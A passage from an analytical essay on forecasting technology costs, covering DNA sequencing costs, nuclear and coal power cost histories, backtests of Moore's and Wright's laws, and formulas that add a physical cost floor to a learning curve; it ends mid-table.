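Church's article contains enough data to attempt an estimate of the camera's part of the cost floor. His system read 400 bases a second, but he noted that imaging devices could collect a billion bytes a minute. If each base takes four one-byte images, one for each colour, such a device could read 4.2 million bases a second, about 10,000 times as many. Thirty-fold coverage of a genome would then take six hours instead of seven years. Assuming the machine costs $500,000 and lasts three years, the camera time for a genome would cost $114 instead of $1.2 million. This floor would have been a good target in 2006, because it correctly implied that costs could fall by a factor of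 thousands.

### What a genome costs now

Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single series will replace the institute's, because laboratories now use different machines for different purposes. Ultima Genomics' UG 100 is one of the cheapest options. It can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, and starting a run takes about an hour of human work, according to Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025).

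The following estimate for 2026 uses that output. The other figures are assumed round numbers, not quoted prices.

| Input | Assumption | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | $80 for sequencing, $15 for preparing the sample | $95 |
| Machine | $1.5 million over three years | $17 |
| Labour | Four staff at $100,000 a year | $13 |
| Analysis | Computing and storage | $10 |
| Total | | $135 |

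A laboratory that ran the machine at a third of its capacity would pay about $195 per genome, because the same machine and staff would handle fewer genomes. A doctor's interpretation would cost extra, and could easily cost more than the sequencing.

If the supplier's gross margin, the share of the price left after manufacturing costs, is two-thirds, the $95 of chemicals costs $32 to make. If half of that is raw materials, they cost $16 and the price-to-materials ratio is about 8, before the laboratory adds any profit. The ratio could plausibly be from 4 to 17, depending on how much of the manufacturing cost is materials.

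Even $16 is far more than the chemistry requires. If a machine makes 1,000 copies of each fragment, the bases it joins together to sequence one genome weigh less than a tenth of a microgram. Nearly all the purchased chemicals wash over the slide unused, so a less wasteful machine could bring the materials cost well below its present level.

### The supplier's margin

The institute's recorded cost of chemicals and machines was the price its suppliers charged. A laboratory that owns a sequencer usually has to buy the chemicals from the same company, and changing supplier means buying a new machine and checking that the results still agree. A dominant supplier can therefore keep its price well above its own costs for years.

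Sequencing companies competed strongly while costs were falling steeply. In 2010 Illumina said its new machine could sequence a genome for $10,000, and its rival Applied Biosystems responded with a figure of $6,000, soon to fall to $3,000, according to Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010). Complete Genomics, which sequenced genomes as a service, was already spending less than $1,000 on chemicals per genome.

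Illumina came to dominate the market, and at the start of 2013 the institute stopped collecting figures for two rival systems, including Applied Biosystems'. The slow decline in cost from 2012 to 2015 and the sudden drop in 2015, which came with largely unchanged chemistry, both fit the idea that Illumina had little reason to cut prices. But the new system also produced much more data by running many machines in parallel, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the drop came from a lower profit margin or a real saving.

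The terms of sale are better evidence. Illumina advertised a $1,000 genome on the new machines, but only for human DNA. Carlson, writing for SynBioBeta, cites a researcher whose sources inside Illumina said the restriction was in the software and the hardware and chemistry could handle other species. If that is right, Illumina could offer a low price to one group of customers and protect its higher prices for the rest.

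A forecaster could not tell from a materials floor or a cost trend that a supplier's margin is about to change. If a new competitor forced the supplier's margin down from two-thirds to one-third, the chemicals priced at $95 in the 2026 estimate would sell for $48. The cost of a genome would drop 35 percent, from $135 to about $88, with no improvement in the technology.

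## Nuclear and coal power: costs that did not collapse

Rockets, solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencing all became much cheaper, which is a large part of why people study them. Looking only at such cases creates a selection bias, because every large gap between price and materials cost seems to close at least partly, and a forecaster will expect the next one to do the same. Statistical studies can have the same bias. Farmer and Lafond had cost data for 66 technologies but tested their forecasts only on the 53 that had clearly improved. Power plants help correct this bias because their cost records go back many decades and, in the United States, show mostly rising costs since about 1970.

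### The materials in a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017) lists the materials in a typical 1,000-megawatt plant of the 1970s. The table combines their quantities with assumed round prices for ordinary materials.

| Material | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Cost per kW |
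|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 179,681 | $60 | $10.78 |
| Carbon steel | 32,731 | $1,000 | $32.73 |
| Stainless steel | 2,080 | $4,000 | $8.32 |
| Copper | 694 | $9,000 | $6.25 |
| Total | | | $58.08 |

Dawson and Sabharwall quote an estimate of $4,100 per kilowatt for a new American plant, assuming the builders have experience building earlier plants of the same design. This is an overnight cost, meaning that it excludes interest. Materials make up 1.4 percent of it, so the price-to-materials ratio is about 71, higher than Musk's figure of roughly 50 for rockets.

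Builders pay more than the prices in the table, because parts that matter for safety need extra testing and paperwork. Dawson and Sabharwall put nuclear-grade structural steel at $4,447 a tonne, against $2,008 for the ordinary kind, and allow 58 hours of labour to install each tonne instead of 13. Even so, their total for all the concrete and steel, including installation, is $207 per kilowatt, or 5 percent of the plant's cost.

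Uranium is cheap too. A plant of this size needs roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year. At an assumed $200 a kilogram, that costs $40 million, or about half a cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. To compare this with the cost of the plant, one has to spread the construction cost over the electricity it produces:

plant cost per kWh = S · R / (8,760 · F)

S is the construction cost per kilowatt, and 8,760 is the hours in a year. F is the capacity factor, the plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. R is the yearly loan payment, including interest, as a share of the amount borrowed, which is 0.081 for a 30-year loan at 7 percent. With S at $4,100 and F at 0.925, building the plant costs 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, eight times as much as the uranium.

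A forecaster using the floor as a target would have concluded that nuclear power had enormous room to get cheaper.

### Construction costs in four countries

American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less, in 2010 dollars, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) fitted Wright's law to 107 American plants and got a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that the cost per kilowatt rose 115 percent each time cumulative capacity doubled.

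Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard reactor designs that American utilities had built most. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. The rise in average cost therefore did not come only from the shift to newer reactor types.

France built its reactors in standard series under a central programme. The cost stayed fairly stable within each design but jumped when the country moved to a larger, more complicated one, as Shangwei Liu explains in the Harvard Belfer Center talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The official French figures are probably too low. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, calculate that the state auditor's total of €73 billion omits €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and that interest brings the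 full cost to €106 billion.

South Korea is the best counterexample. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, and costs fell continuously only in South Korea. In a summary of the same title, the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that the country began with large imported reactors and that one utility designs, builds and runs all its plants. By 2015 a South Korean reactor cost about $2,300 per kilowatt overnight, according to the institute's *Not Dead Yet*.

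Koomey and colleagues object that these figures come from the utility and that no independent auditor has checked them. Export prices give a rough check. Matthew Wald reports in the Breakthrough Journal that the same utility will build two reactors in the Czech Republic for a little over $8,500 per kilowatt, 3.7 times the domestic figure. Inflation, profit and European wages could account for much of the gap. If they do, the low cost depends on building in South Korea as well as on the reactor.

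Liu estimates that Chinese costs have also fallen overall, using data he pieced together from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings. He attributes the fall to replacing foreign equipment and labour with Chinese equivalents. For one of the two main domestic designs, he found no statistically significant learning from repetition.

Lovering and colleagues concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology". Koomey and colleagues replied that costs rose in almost every country after 1970, and that the measured increases would have been larger if Lovering's paper had counted interest. Both points can be true, since South Korea and China show that escalation is avoidable, but large programmes with plenty of experience in the other countries often failed to avoid it.

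### Forecasts that were too low by a factor of three

Forecasts of US nuclear costs were consistently too low by about a factor of three for several decades, according to work by Cooper that Farmer and Lafond cite. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a survey of plants begun after 1970 whose overnight costs exceeded the estimates by 241 percent on average, making them 3.4 times the estimates. IFP describes a 1982 analysis of 75 plants that found final costs of two to four times the first estimate.

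Engineers made most of these estimates from the bottom up, by pricing a design and assuming that the work would go to plan. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had multiplied them by the factor by which their past estimates had been too low. The estimate for two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, was $14 billion when construction began in 2009, and the cost eventually passed $30 billion, according to Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024). Tripling the estimate gives $42 billion, which is too high by a factor of at most 1.4, while the original figure was too low by a factor of more than 2.1.

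Trend extrapolation also worked poorly. Costs fell among the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, and again among plants that utilities ordered at a fixed price between 1964 and 1967, so a forecaster in 1967 would have predicted further falls. By 1977 the trend was upward, which was the right direction, but it was far too steep to extend for long. If costs had risen ninefold in each of the next three decades, they would have reached $6.6 million per kilowatt. IFP puts Vogtle's overnight cost at about $6,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, less than that of the plants begun in the late 1970s.

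The US Department of Energy still expects nuclear plants to become much cheaper as more are built. Pielke quotes its estimate of $6,200 per kilowatt for a well-executed first plant and its target of about $3,600 for later ones, perhaps after 10 to 20 reactors. Reaching that target would require a learning rate of 12 to 15 percent. Most of the estimating guidelines and studies that Eash-Gates and colleagues reviewed assume 1 to 10 percent, and the actual rate in the United States has been negative, meaning that costs rose as more plants were built.

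### Why reactors became more expensive

Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one Westinghouse reactor design into 61 accounts and compared costs in 1976 and 1987. The cost rose steeply even though the design stayed the same, and indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase. IFP cites an industry estimate that labour costs rose by 18.7 percent a year from 1976 to 1988 and material costs by 7.7 percent, while general inflation was 5.5 percent. At those rates, labour costs roughly quadrupled in real terms over the twelve years and material costs rose by 28 percent.

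Much of the labour was wasted. Workers in a 1980 survey lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. More recently, crews at Vogtle and at VC Summer, a South Carolina project that its owners abandoned in 2017, installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines.

Design changes during construction caused much of the rise in nuclear costs. When regulators issued new requirements for a half-built plant, some crews had to remove finished work while others waited. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, estimate the cost of such problems, starting from two 1987 cost models of the same type of 1,144-megawatt plant. The plant costs $1.456 billion and takes 72 months in the model of a well-run project,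 and $2.529 billion and 98 months in the model based on typical American experience. Including interest, the difference is $1.31 billion.

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| Rework | 47.7% |
| Low productivity | 30.1% |
| Interest on the extra cost and time | 18.2% |
| Late supplies | 4.0% |

The two totals come from real projects, but the shares depend on assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues assume that workers on the typical project were 75 percent as productive, a figure based on Vogtle. They also use an interest rate of 4 percent, far below the rates of the 1980s, so the true share for interest was probably higher. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s, or $1.86 of interest for every dollar spent on building.

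People disagree most about how much to blame regulation. IFP makes a strong case for blaming it. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and a 1980 study attributed a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and mid-1970s to new rules. IFP also cites Eash-Gates and colleagues as attributing at least 30 percent of the later increase to regulation. But that estimate covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 percent of the plant's. It also counts only direct interference with the work for safety reasons and excludes redesigns made partly for safety, so regulation's full share of the shell's extra cost could be well above 30 percent.

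The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to more regulation, and Lovering and colleagues found a distinct jump in construction costs after it. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs, but note that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before it. The Cato Institute notes that some rules followed real failures, such as a 1975 cable fire at an Alabama plant, so removing them would have drawbacks as well as savings.

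### Coal power and the price of coal

Coal-fired electricity is a better case for using a floor as a limit, because fuel makes up so much of its cost. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik reconstruct its average American cost from 1882 to 2006. They use the same formula for the plant, then add operation and maintenance, and fuel:

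fuel cost per kWh = (coal price + transport) / (energy content · efficiency)

A coal plant's efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a plant with 33 percent efficiency burns about 10,300 Btu of coal to produce one. If delivered coal costs $2 per million Btu, the fuel costs 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 3 percent efficiency, which the earliest plants did not reach, the fuel would cost 23 cents.

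The next table shows how much each factor changed the cost of electricity, in cents per kilowatt-hour and 2006 dollars.

| Factor | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | −7.03 | −0.08 |
| Plant construction cost | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
| Coal price at the mine | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Transport, energy content and interest rates | +0.50 | +0.20 |
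| Total | −27.24 | +1.76 |

Electricity from coal became 90 percent cheaper between 1902 and 1970, reaching about 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and then rose to about 4.9 cents by 2006. More than half of the fall came from better efficiency, which stopped improving in American plants in the 1960s at 32 to 34 percent. The steam cycle in a modern plant can convert at most about 46 percent of the heat into work, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by nearly a third. European and Japanese plants kept improving, so American builders could have gone further, but their plants would have cost more. Raising efficiency from 33 to 43 percent would cut the fuel cost by only 23 percent.

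The construction costs of coal plants began to rise at about the same time, after falling by a factor of about five since the early 1900s. They doubled between 1970 and 1987. Pollution controls explain part of the rise. One study that McNerney and co-authors cite found that sulphur scrubbers added about 15 percent to a plant's cost and cooling towers about 6 percent, but it left a large part of the rise unexplained. Nuclear rules don't apply to coal plants, so the rise in coal plant costs suggests that those rules were not the only reason reactors became more expensive in those years.

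With efficiency stuck, the fuel cost depended mainly on the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. McNerney and co-authors argue that this is what one should expect of a traded commodity. If everyone knew that coal would be much more expensive in ten years, traders would buy it now and store it, which would raise today's price until the easy profit disappeared. To test the idea, they fit the logarithm of the price, p, to this equation:

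p(t) = γ · p(t−1) + μ + random shock

If γ is 1 and μ is 0, the price follows a random walk, so each year's change is unpredictable and the best forecast is today's price. The estimates are 0.956 ± 0.053 for γ and 0.144 ± 0.174 for μ, which are consistent with a random walk. The typical yearly shock is 8 percent. Independent shocks add up with the square root of time, so after 25 years the typical error is 40 percent on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.5 either way. A fuel floor of 2.1 cents today could easily be 1.4 or 3.1 cents by then.

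Even such an unsteady floor would have improved a forecast made in 1970. The cost of coal electricity had been falling by about 3.4 percent a year since 1902, and extending that trend gives 0.9 cents for 2006, less than a fifth of the actual cost. Fuel had usually made up 50 to 65 percent of the total, or about 1.5 to 2 cents in 1970. The trend forecast would have dropped below that fuel cost by the early 1990s at the latest, so the forecaster should have rejected it. But the floor would not have helped predict the increase in costs by 2006, most of which came from the plants.

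### When a floor binds

The next table compares the cost of materials or fuel with what happened afterwards.

| Product | Materials or fuel as a share of cost or price | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch, 2002 | about 2% | Price per kg fell by a factor of 5.7 by 2026 |
| US nuclear plant, late 1960s | about 4% | Cost rose ninefold in ten years |
| Solar module, 1980 | 69% | Cost fell by a factor of 27 by 2012 |
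| US coal electricity, 1970 | 50–65% | Cost rose 57% by 2006 |

The nuclear share is the $58 of materials divided by $1,500, which is roughly $1,000 in 2010 dollars converted to today's prices. The share was as poor a guide for power plants as it was for rockets and solar modules.

A small share means the cost could physically fall a long way, but someone still has to find a cheaper way to do the rest of the work. Koomey and colleagues argue that this is easier for products that factories make in large numbers, such as solar panels, than for plants that crews build one at a time on site. Small reactors with factory-made parts are an attempt to get the same advantage. The evidence so far is discouraging. Wald reports that Ontario's first four will cost $12,500 per kilowatt before any overruns, more than the large Czech reactors.

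The ratio of a technology's cost to that of its raw materials can also rise because an industry is getting worse. An American reactor of the late 1960s cost about 26 times as much as its raw materials. For one begun ten years later, the ratio was about 155, even assuming it needed 50 percent more material. Anyone who used the ratio to measure how far costs could fall would have become more optimistic as reactors became more expensive.

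An input that makes up a large share of a technology's cost sets a binding floor only if its price and the quantity used are both hard to reduce. Neither was hard to reduce for the silicon in solar modules. But coal's price has no downward trend, American plants had stopped finding ways to burn less coal per unit of electricity, and a coal plant cannot run without it. Reactors also need uranium, but it makes up so little of the cost of nuclear electricity that its price hardly limits a forecast of that cost.

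The coal floor applies only to electricity from coal. A buyer can switch to solar power, which needs no fuel, much as battery makers went below the NMC floor by switching to LFP. McNerney and co-authors suggest that natural gas plants should behave like coal plants, because gas is also a traded commodity. Fuel makes up as much as 70 percent of the cost of their electricity, according to IFP. At that share, eliminating every cost apart from fuel would make the electricity only 30 percent cheaper.

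## Tests of forecasting methods over many technologies

Backtests over dozens of technologies apply the same rule to each one and count every error, so they are less open to selection bias than case studies.

### Six formulas compared

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
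| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

The Nordhaus formula fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a short data series can't show which of them lowered the cost.

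The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law did almost as well. Goddard's formula was worse over short periods, and the formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was worse over long periods.

Each forecast's error was measured as the square root of the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. The typical error started at about 0.17 and rose by 0.025 for each year ahead. After ten years it is 0.42. Squaring that gives 0.18, so the forecast is typically off by a factor of 10^0.18, or 1.5. After twenty years the factor is 2.8.

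The forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from choosing the best formula.

### How the error grows with time

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past costs and extended it, so a forecast could start well above or below the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and treat it as a random walk with drift:

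y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes a product 20 percent more expensive this year, every later forecast starts 20 percent higher, whereas a fitted line assumes the cost will return to the trend. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the fitted line on average, especially for the next few years.

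They tested it on 53 technologies, using only six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They also derived how large the errors should be:

s² = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast τ years ahead, s is the standard deviation of the error on the logarithmic scale. The volatility K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data.

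The first term in the brackets, τ, covers future shocks, which add up over time. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in estimating the past rate of decline. An error of one percentage point in that rate becomes roughly ten points after ten years. For a ten-year forecast, the second term is 20 if the forecaster has five yearly changes in the data and about 3 if there are 33.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. One reason is that cost changes tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast decline is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond describe this persistence with a number, θ, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors. For long forecasts based on long data series, Lafond and colleagues give a simple correction, which is to multiply the formula by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ at 0.63 the multiplier is 1.9:

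s² = 1.9 · K² · (τ + τ²/m)

θ is uncertain. The estimates for individual technologies average 0.25, which gives a multiplier of 1.5, but the resulting ranges are too narrow to account for the errors Farmer and Lafond observed.

### A ten-year forecast with a range

The water pump from the first section costs $70 to make, and its cost falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, so Moore's law predicts a cost of $25.75 after ten years. Suppose its maker has records of 33 yearly changes with a volatility of 15 percent, the figures that Farmer and Lafond use for solar modules.

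The bracketed term is 10 + 100/33, or 13.03. Multiplying it by 1.9 and by 0.15² gives an s² of 0.557, so s is 0.746. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.46 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 4.3. The range runs from $5.96 to $111. There is a 9 percent chance that the pump will cost more than it does today.

| Volatility | Factor either way | 95 percent range |
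|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | $15.80 to $41.90 |
| 10% | 2.7 | $9.71 to $68.30 |
| 15% | 4.3 | $5.96 to $111 |

The middle row is typical for a technology with this rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile, and their fitted line gives a volatility of 9.6 percent for a 10 percent decline. Volatility was 2 percent for milk, 24 percent for transistors and 83 percent for DNA sequencing.

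Their own forecast for solar modules started from a price of $0.82 a watt in 2013. For 2026 it implies a price of 22 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range of 4 cents to $1.25. Assuming US consumer prices have risen 42 percent since 2013, modules sold in September 2026 for between 8 cents a watt in China and 21 cents in the United States, also in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was too high, by a factor of almost three for China. All the prices are well inside the range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak test.

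Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, but few of their series were long enough to test more. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) found a less clear result for 12 technologies. Forecasts based on more data had a smaller average bias, but their errors were about 50 percent more spread out. Giving recent years more weight also generally reduced the bias and increased the spread. Using all the data is a sensible default, although it would have failed badly for DNA sequencing in 2012.

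At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's method predicted. Fewer series are long enough to test such forecasts, so the evidence for this bias is weaker.

### Experience curves and causation

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law with 51 technologies. They show that Wright's law can clearly beat Moore's law only if cumulative production grows unevenly. When production booms and then slumps, a forecaster can see whether the cost follows production, and so measure the learning rate more accurately.

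But cumulative production is usually smooth, because each year adds only a little to the total. If production grows by an average of 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points. The errors from the two laws therefore usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but its forecasts in the test used the true figures for later production.

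With so little difference in accuracy, these backtests can't show that production causes costs to fall. Computer memory became 36 percent cheaper each year and sodium only 1.3 percent, yet sodium has the higher fitted learning rate, at 56 percent compared with 38 percent for memory. Sodium's cumulative production grew so slowly that it would take almost 60 years to double, and the data cover only 16 years, so its learning rate is an extrapolation to a doubling that nobody observed. That rate also depends on an estimate of how much sodium producers had made before the data began.

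Technologies whose production fell would be a better test, but Nagy and colleagues found few. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and co-authors, who measured experience by the number of new patents each year. Costs fell exponentially even in fields where that number did not grow exponentially, which is evidence that something other than experience was lowering costs.

Forecast errors matter most for subsidies. For Brazilian ethanol, Alberth used experience curves to estimate how much extra buyers would pay in total before ethanol became as cheap as petrol. The estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten until buyers had spent about 70 percent of that extra amount.

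### Turning logarithms back into money

Alberth tested forecasts for one to six doublings of cumulative production and found almost no average bias in the logarithm of the cost. The same forecasts were too low on average when measured in money, and this bias grew with the number of doublings.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that two products will cost $10 each. One ends up costing $20 and the other $5. On a logarithmic scale the two errors cancel, but the average cost is $12.50, 25 percent more than the forecast. A cost can end up further above its forecast than below it, because it cannot fall below zero.

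If errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average cost is the central forecast multiplied by exp(s²/2). For the pump with 15 percent volatility, that is $25.75 × 1.32, or $34. The central forecast is a median, so the cost is as likely to be above it as below it. A budget for many technologies should use the average, because the sum of the medians will probably be too low.

### Which technologies the data cover

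Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Only four technologies are computer or electronic hardware.

Technologies with longer data series have more weight in the results, because they allow forecasts from more starting years and over longer horizons. Milk has 79 years of data and supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight, and when they removed half of the technologies at random, so the findings don't depend on milk.

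Hindsight is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to pick the 53 improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave out the other 13. The cost of nuclear electricity, one of the 13, rose about 13 percent a year in their data. The error formula therefore applies to technologies that keep improving, and the true chance that a cost will rise is higher than the 9 percent calculated for the pump.

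### Experts against models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Jing Meng and co-authors, 2021) tests expert judgement and four models based on Moore's or Wright's law against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. The forecast ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, should have contained the true cost about nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. Experts also tend to give narrower ranges than the models for 2030, which suggests that they are still overconfident.

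Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and co-authors think this was probably because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors have a common cause, and the six technologies provide much weaker evidence than six independent tests would. The forecasts also covered at most ten years. Meng and co-authors warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

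*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries. Lowering every estimate to correct for this would be wrong for a technology like nuclear power.

Expert judgement is only a partial stand-in for bottom-up estimates. An expert may have added up parts and labour, extended a price chart, or recalled what a supplier said. An elicitation usually records the answer but not the full calculation behind it, so poor results don't show which of these methods failed. A bottom-up estimate lists its quantities and prices, so a reader can later check which were wrong.

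Experts may do better when asked how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be customised for each site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which Sievert and co-authors asked experts these questions, then assigned learning rates based on the past behaviour of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is promising for new technologies with no price history, but the test covered only three technologies and took place after their costs were known.

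### The missing test of physical floors

None of these backtests includes physical cost floors or bottom-up estimates. The closest comparison covers a single technology, solar modules. In *Learning from the Sun*, Schaeffer, Alsema and colleagues (2004) compared bottom-up studies and experience-curve projections with actual module prices.

Alberth reports that neither engineering studies nor experience curves were very accurate, partly because forecasters assumed that the market would keep growing at its latest rate, which was sometimes as high as 50 percent a year. Schaeffer concluded that engineering studies had "always been far too optimistic". Experience-curve forecasts were generally closer to the actual prices, though some were just as bad.

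The later bottom-up estimates were too high for solar modules and batteries, but too low for nuclear plants by a factor of about three. A forecaster therefore can't correct bottom-up estimates for all technologies with the same adjustment.

Alberth also mentions a 1999 study by Zweibel, which considered minimum material costs for thin-film solar modules and concluded that the modules could cost a third of a dollar per watt. That is about 66 cents today, since consumer prices have roughly doubled. Silicon modules now sell in China for about a sixth of that. Zweibel's figure was useful as a target because it correctly implied that solar could become far cheaper, but it would have been far too high as a lower limit for solar in general.

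The tests also left out many of the technologies for which a floor should help most. Alberth deliberately chose technologies that were still growing, while noting that cost floors appear mainly in mature ones. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize, sugar and electricity from gas, whose costs depend heavily on a raw material or fuel. Gambhir and colleagues add that material shortages or fundamental limits on efficiency could stop costs from falling as they have in the past. A backtest on technologies that have not reached such limits can't show how accurate a trend forecast would be for technologies that have.

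The evidence on whether trend extrapolation or physical floors give better cost forecasts comes from individual cases. One clear advantage of trend extrapolation is that its users can estimate their likely error from thousands of past forecasts. Nobody can yet do this for a forecast based on a physical floor, such as a prediction that in ten years a technology will cost twice as much as its materials.

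There is little evidence even on trend extrapolation. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that apply it to technology and found 25 relevant ones among 5,498 results. They note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

A fair test of cost floors would need a list of the materials used in each technology at many past dates, with the quantities and prices known at the time, and a fixed rule for turning each floor into a dated forecast. Material prices are the easier part. Farmer and Lafond mention data on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Past quantities are much harder to find, and they changed a great deal in solar modules and batteries.

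## Forecasts that combine a floor with a trend

A trend has no lower limit and a floor has no date, so some forecasters put the two into one formula:

C(x) = F + (C₀ − F) · (x/x₀)^(−b)

F is the floor, and the other symbols are those of Wright's law. Experience reduces only the part of the cost above F. Most of the solar modellers' floors worked this way, and Hsieh and colleagues stacked two such curves to forecast battery prices. The formula shows how much production it takes to get close to the floor, which the launch forecast that multiplied fuel cost by a typical ratio did not.

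### How much a floor changes the forecast

The table starts from a cost of $100 and applies a 20 percent learning rate to the part above the floor.

| Floor | Cost after three doublings | Effect of floor | Cost after ten doublings | Effect of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $51.20 | | $10.74 | |
| $2 | $52.18 | +2% | $12.52 | +17% |
| $10 | $56.08 | +10% | $19.66 | +83% |
| $50 | $75.60 | +48% | $55.37 | +416% |

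If the trend alone would reduce the cost to a fraction s of today's cost, and the floor is a fraction f of today's cost, then adding the floor raises the trend-only forecast by a fraction f · (1/s − 1). When the trend has halved the cost, s is 0.5 and the increase equals f. Three doublings that each cut the cost by 20 percent nearly halve it, so a 2 percent floor raises the forecast by about 2 percent and a 50 percent floor raises it by about 48 percent. After ten such doublings, the increase is 8.3 times f.

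Someone forecasting a few doublings ahead can ignore a floor as low as the 2 percent Musk calculated for rockets, even if that estimate is off by a factor of two. Fuel makes up half or more of the cost of coal power, so that floor changes even a short forecast.

### Why past costs don't reveal the floor

Fitting F to past data along with the learning rate rarely works. Suppose a product's cost has fallen from $100 to $32.77 over five doublings. A curve with no floor and a 20 percent learning rate passes through both points. So does a curve with a $10 floor and a 24 percent learning rate on the cost above the floor. Between those points the curves differ by at most 3.4 percent, while the cost of a typical improving technology fluctuates by something like 10 percent a year. Ten doublings later, the curve with no floor gives $3.52 and the curve with a floor gives $11.46.

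A forecaster can estimate the floor, F, from cost data only once the cost is close to it, and by then no longer needs the formula. Until then, the forecaster has to get F from engineering knowledge, such as a parts list or a physical limit.

After choosing F, the forecaster should also refit the learning rate. Three doublings after the cost reaches $32.77, the refitted curve gives $19.98. Adding the $10 floor but keeping the old 20 percent rate gives $21.66, which is too high because the old rate already includes any slowing the floor caused in the past.

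### Forecasting the parts separately

A floor is the extreme case, in which one part of a product never gets cheaper. More often, all the parts get cheaper at different speeds. For example, a product that costs $100 today might have two parts, one with a learning rate of 30 percent and the other with a rate of 5 percent.

| Doublings from today | Fast part | Slow part | Total | Slow part's share |
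|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | $204.08 | $34.99 | $239.07 | 15% |
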